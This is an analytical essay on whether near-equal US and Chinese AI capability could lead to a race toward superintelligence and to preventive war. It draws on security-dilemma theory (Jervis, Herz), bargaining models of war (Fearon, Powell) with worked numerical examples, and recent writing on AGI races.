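# Near-equal AI powers, arms races and the risk of preventive war

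## The argument and its terms

Two great powers with roughly equal artificial intelligence (AI) may race to build superintelligence if each fears that it would let the other dominate. The same fear may tempt one of them to attack before the other pulls ahead. Nearly all writing on the subject is about the United States and China.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive domains. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Authors draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places. Karl Mueller, writing in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International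 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), counts the capacity for autonomous self-improvement as part of AGI, so his "AGI race" is close to what others call a race to superintelligence.

Two powers have AI parity when their AI is close enough in capability that neither can be sure of a usable advantage. A country can trail by some months and still be at parity if those months make no difference to what its armed forces or economy can do. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat this advantage as the real goal of a race. In their view, any AI powerful enough to provide it is a plausible target for a race, and coming second is much less frightening if AI does not provide it.

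An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do engineering and research for the next generation of systems, which then does the same work better and faster. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could also improve hardware, both the quality of AI chips and the capacity to make them. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything, and this disagreement about speed matters a good deal for the risk of war.

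### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack; Israel acted on what Iraq might do with one years later. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces had massed in the Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking.

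The political scientist Jack Levy separates preemption from preventive war by motive. Preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want war in the short term because they expect to lose relative power. Some analysts think the distinction is less clear. A University of Maryland study, the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), noted that academics who accused the Bush administration of blurring the terms had trouble distinguishing them themselves, and attributed much of the distinction to moral preference. The distinction is still useful for AI because the two fears call for different remedies. A government can calm a rival that expects an imminent strike by standing its forces down, but this won't reassure a rival that is worried about the power the government could gain from a data center.

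Writers who warn of "preemptive" war over AI mostly describe preventive war. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) for attacks on American data centers and chip plants before superintelligence exists, and again in their shorter version of the argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In both, China would attack to prevent the future loss of its nuclear deterrent, with no American attack under way. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) uses the more precise term "preventive sabotage" to describe what states would threaten against any rival's bid for AI dominance under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence.

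Mueller's definition of a preventive attack includes actions that may not look like war, such as missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, if the aim is to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. Some of these cost little, and a state could carry out some of them without anyone being sure who was responsible. That makes them easier to consider than an invasion, though an attacker would still have to guess how the victim would respond.

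### The argument in five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders believe that superintelligence would give its owner dominance over other states. This premise concerns belief only.
2. Two powers are close in AI, so either could reach superintelligence first. This premise concerns a fact.
3. Neither power can see how near the other is. This also concerns a fact, namely what intelligence services are able to find out.
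4. Each power therefore races on expectation alone, before superintelligence exists. The motive here is a belief, although the racing, if it happens, is something outsiders can check.
5. The side that thinks it is about to lose has a reason to attack. This premise concerns belief only.

The evidence on these premises comes from international-relations theory, game models, measurements of AI capability, history, war games, and what the two governments say and do.

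The first premise, that superintelligence would confer dominance, can lead to war even if it is wrong, as long as leaders believe it. Whether it is true matters a great deal to how a war would end, but much less to whether one starts. Levy's 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions that their state is declining relative to a rising adversary, and their fear of what follows. Mueller applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that for deterrence, what decision-makers expect of AGI matters more than how fast it is coming or what it will do when it arrives.

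One side might also not believe in the threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes whether American superintelligence would disempower China from whether Beijing believes it would. The paper predicts that Beijing's belief will closely track the truth, because China has capable spies. But it also notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, today's frontier AI, will ever scale to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has little reason to race and no reason to attack.

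Researchers disagree about the third premise. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because rivals could watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' movements. IAPS likewise doubts that American security is good enough to keep China from tracking technical progress. Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, which satellites can count in a field, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

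These positions are more compatible than they look. A satellite may well show that a rival has built an enormous data center, but not whether the system inside it is three months or three years from superintelligence. The premise requires only ignorance of how close the system is. Spies inside the project could supply part of the answer, but they would be reporting researchers' guesses, since the researchers themselves may not know how far they have to go.

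Kreps concludes from this that the dangerous period is the ambiguous one before AGI, so she argues that fast development that rivals can observe might be safer than slow development that they cannot. Her case assumes moderate transparency, with published evaluations and visible computing use. It is therefore an argument for removing the third premise, and it does not imply that a fast race in secret would be safer.

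The fourth premise describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe and so provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. The premise also requires each side to think that the other is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the assumptions behind any call to race, and point out that without it there is no urgent need to race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at present, but add that an American campaign to win a race could bring one about, roughly as the premise implies.

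The last premise most needs defending, since the reasons against attacking can easily outweigh a reason to attack. A government facing defeat in the race might prefer to negotiate, but negotiation runs into a commitment problem, which Robert Powell modeled formally. A deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Even so, an attack on a nuclear power looks rational only if the attacker expects the fighting to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman concede that full-scale nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as letting the United States win. Their scenario depends on Chinese leaders judging that a cyber or conventional strike, or conceivably a tactical nuclear one, could remove the American lead without provoking that retaliation.

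Mueller suggests other reasons China might not attack. It might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing what it can, and then putting the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a system belonging to a private company.

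Mueller observes that a state that had just developed AGI might also attack, to keep its rivals from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash therefore ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to others.

### Parity that could end suddenly

Equal power can be dangerous because both sides may expect it to end abruptly. A gap too small to matter today could become decisive once an intelligence explosion begins.

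Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this claim in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had what he estimates was a 20 to 30 year lead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a state two or three years ahead in superintelligence would have the same lead that the coalition had over Iraq.

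Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could be decisive, but the same arithmetic does not support this. At ten times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals about twenty months of ordinary progress, and a lead of that size has seldom settled a war between great powers. His claim depends on his separate assumption that a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that is substantially superhuman, and that the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built new weapons.

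Katzke and Futerman's whole argument requires that superintelligence give a state a decisive military advantage suddenly. If its power grew only gradually, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level, or could see the result coming and interfere in time. The advantage must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate is not defenseless. They infer from this that an attack to stop superintelligence would have to come before it exists. A gradual shift would also leave a window for attack, but a long one in which rivals could copy the technology or bargain.

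James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects both conditions. He expects long lags between an AI-generated idea and a working military capability, because engineering, production and training take time. He also does not think AGI could enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defense against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could still use decoys and other means of delivery, and the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions.

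Fearon goes further and suggests that equality could restrain both sides. If each country's AGI could penetrate the other's military networks, no commander could be sure that a complex operation would work, or tell whether a failure came from enemy interference or an ordinary fault. He writes that rough symmetry between the two sides' abilities could be "a mild force for peace", because starting a conflict would be riskier. This is a good point, but it applies to a world in which both powers already have AGI. It doesn't help a government decide what to do in the months when it suspects that only the other side is about to get something much better.

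Katzke and Futerman allow that China might also hold back from attacking at an earlier stage, if it thought it had a fair chance of winning the race. They do not find this reassuring, because the race would have to be so close that neither side kept any time in reserve for safety. Aschenbrenner regards such a neck-and-neck race as the worst case and wants the United States to hold a lead of about two years, enough to pause for safety work when necessary. But Beijing would then see that it was losing, so a wider American lead would reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety while strengthening China's motive to attack.

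### From Bostrom to Rendall and colleagues

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, already contained the main elements of the argument. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first might take over the world, and for the observation that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. They also cite its view that war would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

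Ten years later Aschenbrenner used the prospect of dominance to argue for racing. He thought an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight contest, because either side could break out too easily, and he concluded that the democracies had to win. Katzke and Futerman replied in December 2024 by accepting his premises for the sake of argument. If superintelligence would give the United States dominance and China understood this, they argued, China would have good reason to stop the United States from building it. They saw only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war: China might fail to grasp what was at stake, the project might stay secret, or China might expect to win. They argued that the first would remove the reason for racing and that the second was improbable.

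Rendall and colleagues made the same complaint about Aschenbrenner in October 2026. They thought he seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They describe several ways a race could lead to war, which they see as one of three dangers, along with being overtaken by the rival and losing control of the AI.

Automation is one route to war. A race would speed the spread of military AI, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and might lead a weaker nuclear power to hand part of its launch decision to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Uncertainty is another route. Because AI "escapes easy counting", two governments could look at the same balance and each conclude that it would win, and one of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Fear of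 a coming shift in the balance is the route closest to the five premises. A state might worry that its rival's AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a shield that no missile could get through. Even if such worries were unjustified, they might make governments quick to attack in a crisis, and a war that began that way would be preemptive in the strict sense. Taiwan is a further risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status is already a possible cause of war.

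Their reasons for doubt are substantial. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI program, and bombing its data centers would mean striking a nuclear-armed state. The authors find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop the other from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Some analysts they cite also think espionage would soon erase any lead.

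Most of these doubts concern the present, and the one about disbelief is the least likely to last. It would weaken with each advance that made superintelligence seem more plausible, and would carry little weight once a government could see its rival's AI improving itself month by month. The nuclear objection is stronger, but Rendall and colleagues do not treat it as conclusive. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

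## Why near-equal rivals arm out of fear

The claim that fear alone would make two powers race toward superintelligence depends on an older theory about states with no authority above them. The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He thought that it arises wherever groups live side by side without a common government. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, each keeps competing for power, even if none wants conquest. Herz was writing in the first years of the atomic bomb, but he considered the nuclear standoff only an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

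The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of understanding. People know their own motives are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could find them threatening. Butterfield called this inability to enter into the other side's "counter-fear" the "irreducible dilemma", and he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming it. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a 2008 article on Herz and the nuclear age, Herz disagreed. He thought that leaders who understood the dilemma could ease it, though he later lost confidence that the United States would.

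In Booth and Wheeler's account of the dilemma, a government must first interpret what a rival's military preparations are for, and then decide whether to deter or reassure the rival. A government that wrongly suspects its rival creates hostility that neither side intended, and it exposes itself to coercion if it wrongly trusts the rival.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two simple games to examine when states can cooperate. One, the stag hunt, comes from Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, holding back from arming corresponds to hunting the stag, and arming to chasing the rabbit. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 4 the best outcome and 1 the worst.

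Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in what each side likes best, which is mutual restraint in the stag hunt and being the only side armed in the prisoner's dilemma.

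Jervis only ranks the outcomes, but treating the ranks as points shows when reassurance can work. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. An inspection or a visible halt that raises p from 40 to 60 percent will change what A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and arming is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so arming is always better by one point. If they play only once, A will arm even if it is certain that B won't, so reassurance won't help.

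Reassurance can fail in the stag hunt too. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited, or holding back when the other side does not, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Suppose that being exploited is worth −10 rather than 1. A should now hold back only if p, the probability that the other side holds back, is above 12/13, or about 92 percent. A government that expects to lose its independence if a rival builds superintelligence is in much the same position as the starving hunter. It could prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still build, because it was only 80 percent sure that the rival would hold back.

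Jervis also noted that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when the players expect to meet again indefinitely. A player who cheats then loses the other's future cooperation, and governments can divide a large bargain into small steps so that no single betrayal does much harm. Superintelligence may weaken this remedy, because if it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish the winner afterwards. Before then, the remedy would still work if progress came in steps that both sides could check, but less well as they got closer to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman offer the more hopeful reading that the payoffs of a superintelligence race resemble the stag hunt.

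Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the Persian–Afghan frontier. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Spirals and deterrence

The spiral model describes how states that want only security end up as enemies. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the model's rational foundation. One state arms to protect itself. Its rival sees the weapons but not the motive, and arms in return. The first state knows it means no harm and can think of no innocent reason for the rival to object, so it takes the rival's reaction as evidence of aggression.

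Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and recommended reminding any nation that felt threatened of the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, Soviet leaders who complained about the treaty were practically admitting that they planned aggression.

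The deterrence model starts with a state that wants more than it has. Such a state takes concessions as weakness, so its rivals can prevent war by arming and standing firm, and may cause one by trying to reassure it. Jervis's example is British policy toward Hitler. The British were inclined to believe, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy might have worked if Germany had been content with its position, but it was not, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

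The two models therefore imply opposite responses to the same military buildup, and a government has to choose between them without knowing its rival's motives. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states should assume the worst because the worst is possible. That advice is sensible for a government facing a Hitler. But two governments that want only to be left alone will produce the spiral if they both follow it.

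### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought two things determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Combining the two gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
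|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, even states satisfied with what they have acquire the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking is often their best way to protect themselves. Arms races are likely, and a crisis can easily turn into a war. Jervis's closest example is Europe before 1914.

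When defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike, each side's arms still worry the other, but they add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's. A state can respond to a buildup with a smaller one, so the competition tends to settle down. Jervis thought this case was the closest to most of history.

If offense has the advantage but observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive arms, and it will get some warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive ones. It still has to watch carefully, because an attack might succeed. In the doubly stable world, where defense has the advantage and observers can tell the weapons apart, states also get warning, and attacks are likely to fail.

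Jervis divides the question of whether attack or defense has the advantage into cost and timing. The cost question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. The timing question, which matters most in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike first with existing forces or to absorb the rival's attack.

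No state can defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis treats mutual deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because the attacker will be destroyed in turn and both sides can have a second-strike force at the same time. This reverses the usual labels. Hunting a rival's missile submarines or shielding one's own cities counts as offensive, because it might let a state attack without suffering retaliation. Missiles on submarines count as defensive, because they are poor weapons for destroying the other side's submarines.

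Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914, most leaders thought that offense had a large advantage and that the next war would be short. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood their own weapons, each army would have rushed to its own trenches rather than into enemy territory, and Europe could have been in the doubly stable world. Between the wars, Britain and France made the opposite mistake and relied too much on defense.

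Jervis's theory identifies conditions that make peaceful states more afraid of each other and explains why they might arm without wanting war, but it doesn't give the probability that they will fight. Jervis admitted that no historical case completely fits the doubly dangerous world, and that his theory cannot easily explain how the European powers avoided war in several crises before 1914. Applying the theory to AI is harder still because nobody has seen a war between states with advanced AI systems, so leaders have little experience to correct their beliefs.

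### Can a rival tell what AI is for?

A fort can keep an army out but cannot invade anyone, so Jervis considers it the clearest example of a defensive weapon. AI is not limited to defense in this way. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank, find weaknesses in a country's own networks so that engineers can fix them, or find weaknesses in a rival's networks for hackers to exploit. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could strengthen cybersecurity as well as undermine it. The difference is in how the owner uses the model, which outsiders cannot reliably see.

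Copying makes the problem worse because a company with enough chips can run more copies of a trained model without training it again. Jervis valued a clear distinction between offensive and defensive weapons partly because aggressors would have to build and deploy offensive ones before attacking, which takes time and is hard to hide. A government with access to a large commercial computing network could move part of it to military research or hacking without building anything new. Its rival would have much less warning than if the government were building a new tank army.

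A state also can't tell whether a rival's intentions are peaceful from the fact that it is building a data center. Jervis notes that states were more alarmed when a rival acquired transport facilities with no commercial value, because only a military motive could explain them. A data center nearly always has a plausible commercial explanation, but other states can't conclude from this that its purpose is peaceful, or that it will stay peaceful under a later government.

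Threatening uses of AI become somewhat easier to tell from others when armed forces deploy it. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that a military needs models that it has tested, certified and integrated into its operations, and that American certification can take more than a year. Submarine-detection networks and missile interceptors are also physical systems that a rival has some chance of noticing. Jervis's reasoning about nuclear weapons implies that these uses of AI should cause the most alarm, so a government could offer reassurance by giving them up.

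Jervis noted in 1978 that a state may study how to find submarines in order to protect its own. AI developers can likewise say that they research cyberattacks in order to defend against them, and a suspicious rival will find that claim hard to disprove.

### The dispute over attack and defense

Analysts who disagree about whether AI favors attackers are often thinking of different weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that AI could help states or terrorists invent new biological weapons. The balance of costs there seems to favor the attacker, since a defender may have to protect a whole population against something a small team designed. Fearon's argument about decoys and other countermeasures concerns nuclear forces, where an attacker must find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once. Rendall and colleagues also argue that AGI could in some respects make nuclear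 weapons more likely to survive an attack.

Whether attack or defense has the advantage may also depend on how much the two sides spend. Jervis's test compares one dollar of attack with one dollar of defense, but the result for the first billion dollars may not hold for the hundredth billion. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine this question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2021), which Rendall and colleagues cite in connection with the claim that AI favors attackers.

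A made-up software example shows how it could reverse. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If each finds 10 at random, about 9 of the attacker's discoveries will still be usable. If each finds 50, about 25 will be, but if each finds 99, only about one will be. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Two equal powers could become safer by investing heavily, though they would first have to pass through a more dangerous period.

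The same example shows why equality matters. If the attacker finds 99 flaws and the defender only 50, the attacker can still use about 50. Here the difference in ability matters more than whether the technology generally favors attackers or defenders. Real networks are more complicated, because defenders are slow to install fixes and new software brings new flaws. But this is the kind of gap that worries a government afraid of falling behind.

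As far as the survival of their homelands is concerned, the United States and China are now closest to the world in which the security dilemma persists but both sides may be able to feel safe. AI for attack and AI for defense look alike, but the threat of nuclear retaliation protects each country as a strong defense would. Each might fear that superintelligence would overcome that retaliation and move them both into the doubly dangerous world. If Fearon is right that it could not, the competition could still be expensive and unpleasant, but the most important reason for panic would disappear.

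### Racing before the technology exists

When offense has the advantage, Jervis argues, a state cannot wait for unambiguous evidence that its rival is building new weapons. Even a rich state cannot count on its economy, because the war may be over before its factories can make more weapons. A technology that takes years to develop creates similar pressure. If a government waits for proof that its rival has superintelligence, it may be too late to start developing its own.

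Jervis describes the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb as a dispute about how dangerous it would be to come second. Neither country had the bomb yet. Opponents of the program thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their argument did not depend on evidence that the Soviet program was ahead, only on the possibility that it was.

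A small gap makes waiting even harder. According to Jervis, a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. A large technological lead provides a similar margin. Suppose a government would lose six months by pausing to find out whether its rival will also pause. If the rival keeps going, a government that started two years ahead will still be 18 months ahead, but one that started two months ahead will be four months behind. Wide gaps can also cause fear, particularly on the weaker side, but the leader can then risk making the first concession, while near-equal rivals may both feel unable to.

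Equality can also reassure rivals. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers argued that a state that settles for rough equality, rather than seeking superiority, may persuade its rival that it wants only to protect itself. Jervis notes in a footnote that this argument assumes defense has the advantage. If it does, two equal powers can both be safe, and a few months' difference in AI hardly matters. But if a small lead could become decisive, a state that accepts equality also accepts a substantial risk of losing, and its rival will find an offer to do so much harder to believe.

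### Ambition instead of fear

One objection is that a government may simply want dominance. Booth and Wheeler hold that once a state judges its rival to be a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. They add that the judgment may be wrong, since defensive moves can look aggressive. A government that would most like to be armed while its rival is not has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, and it will exploit its rival's restraint whenever it can.

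This objection weakens the case for reassurance much more than the prediction of a race. A government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate will race, and its rival will race to avoid being dominated. The two motives may also be impossible to separate. Jervis thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening position, because German leaders thought war was the best way to do both. If leaders believe that whoever comes second in AI will lose its independence, a government that wants only to be safe has reason to try to come first, and its conduct will look the same as that of a government that wants to dominate. If a government did want to dominate, reassurance would fail, and agreements would have to rely on inspection and penalties for cheating.

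### A race with no finish line

The Cipher Brief article disputes the premise of the race, arguing that AI develops continuously and that no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. Competitors copy each other's advances, it says, and most of the benefit goes to whoever spreads AI through its economy and armed forces first. The author thinks the American strategy repeats the race for the atomic bomb, even though AI works differently.

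If this is right, both the gains from exploiting a rival and the losses from being exploited are much smaller than the theory of a race to superintelligence requires. The United States and China would also deal with each other repeatedly, and each could respond to the other's next advance. Jervis expected cooperation to be easier under these conditions, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Some danger would remain because a country that adopted AI faster could gradually become stronger, but its rival would have years to respond.

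However, gradual improvement in AI can still produce a sudden military advantage if AI starts to speed up its own development or becomes good enough to find a rival's submarines. Gradual progress so far is therefore weak evidence that future changes will be gradual. Even a government that expects no sudden advantage would have reason to arm if it thought its rival expected one and was racing to get it.

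## When an expected shift in power makes attack rational

Governments can arm against each other for decades without fighting, so the fear behind an arms race does not by itself explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight instead of bargaining. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, and both know this in advance. They would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war would end in, and keep what the fighting would destroy.

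Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. Each has a one-half chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to either side, and both will prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, the shares for A that both sides prefer to war run from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs. A change in the balance of power moves this range but does not eliminate it. If A would win nine times out of ten, B should concede more.

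Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete because they don't show why states fight instead of negotiating. Without a world government, nothing stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose something so expensive. The security dilemma explains why one state's weapons frighten another, but not why the two cannot negotiate. Fearon criticizes the usual account of preventive war for the same reason. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer the declining state a deal.

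*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a deal is possible even when the prize cannot be divided, as may be true of world dominance. A war between equals amounts to a coin toss that destroys part of the prize, so both would do better to toss an actual coin. Governments don't settle disputes this way because the loser could refuse to honor the result.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight: private information and commitment problems. Private information is what a government knows about its own forces and resolve but its rival does not. Because each side can gain by exaggerating, neither believes what the other says. Before the war of 1904, most Russian leaders badly underestimated the Japanese military. They had no reason to trust a Japanese announcement of its strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, winning would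 have become harder. A state whose AI could break into its rival's military networks would have the same difficulty, because any demonstration convincing enough to win concessions might also show the rival which flaws to repair.

Powell thinks private information explains less about why wars happen than scholars have supposed. If ignorance were the only cause of war, states would settle once they understood each other, but Britain fought Hitler in 1939 partly because it understood him better than it had in 1936. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler's designs on land in the east.

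This limits what openness about AI can achieve. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps proposes developing AI quickly while letting rivals observe the development. That would help two governments that misjudge each other, but it would help much less if both correctly saw that one was about to overtake the other.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

In Powell's explanation, A is strong today, but B will be stronger tomorrow. To avoid a war now, B must offer A at least as much as A could get by fighting. B can hand over everything in dispute today and promise A a generous share tomorrow, but A knows that B will then be strong enough to demand better terms. If today's concession plus the part of the promise that A can believe is worth less than what A could win by fighting, A attacks before B grows stronger.

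Powell expresses this as a general condition. Let M be what a state can secure by fighting, V the total value that the two are dividing over time, and δ (delta) the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δM_B(tomorrow) − M_B(today) > V − [M_A(today) + M_B(today)]

The left side measures how much B's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each state could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

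Neither government in this scenario has misjudged anything or needs to be especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of bargaining power, though it still would not have invaded the United States. Similarly, a government might fear that a rival with superintelligence could dictate terms on trade, territory or alliances without attacking.

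The rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce their incentive to attack. An AI leader could in principle share models or chips, though each transfer would shrink the lead it was racing to get.

### A worked example

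The following illustration is in Powell's manner, with invented numbers. A is deciding whether to attack B, which is growing stronger.

- p is A's probability of winning a war today, and p′ its probability of winning one tomorrow.
- d is the share of all future value that war destroys.
- δ is the weight on the next period and everything after it, so today counts for 1 − δ.

The total value is 1. If A attacks now, it expects to get p(1 − d). If it waits, the most that B can do is concede everything today, which is worth 1 − δ. From tomorrow on, B will offer only just enough to keep A from fighting. That is p′(1 − d), and it carries the weight δ. So even if B concedes everything today, A attacks when

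p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δp′(1 − d)

The example assumes that both governments know the numbers and care only about average outcomes. It also assumes that the winner of a war takes everything permanently, the balance shifts only once, war destroys the same share whenever it happens, and nobody can enforce a promise. Once B is stronger, it makes the demands, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, so it keeps everything the two save by not fighting.

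Let δ be 0.9 and d be 0.3. Today then accounts for a tenth of all value, and war destroys 30 percent of it.

| Situation | p to p′ | Attack now | Most that waiting can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity about to collapse | 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13 | Attack |
| Slow decline from parity | 0.5 to 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.38 | No attack |
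| Weak state in decline | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.11 | No attack |
| Leader about to lose its lead | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Attack |

The weak state and the state at parity both lose nine tenths of their chance of winning, but only the state at parity attacks. Rearranging the condition shows why:

(p − δp′)(1 − d) > 1 − δ

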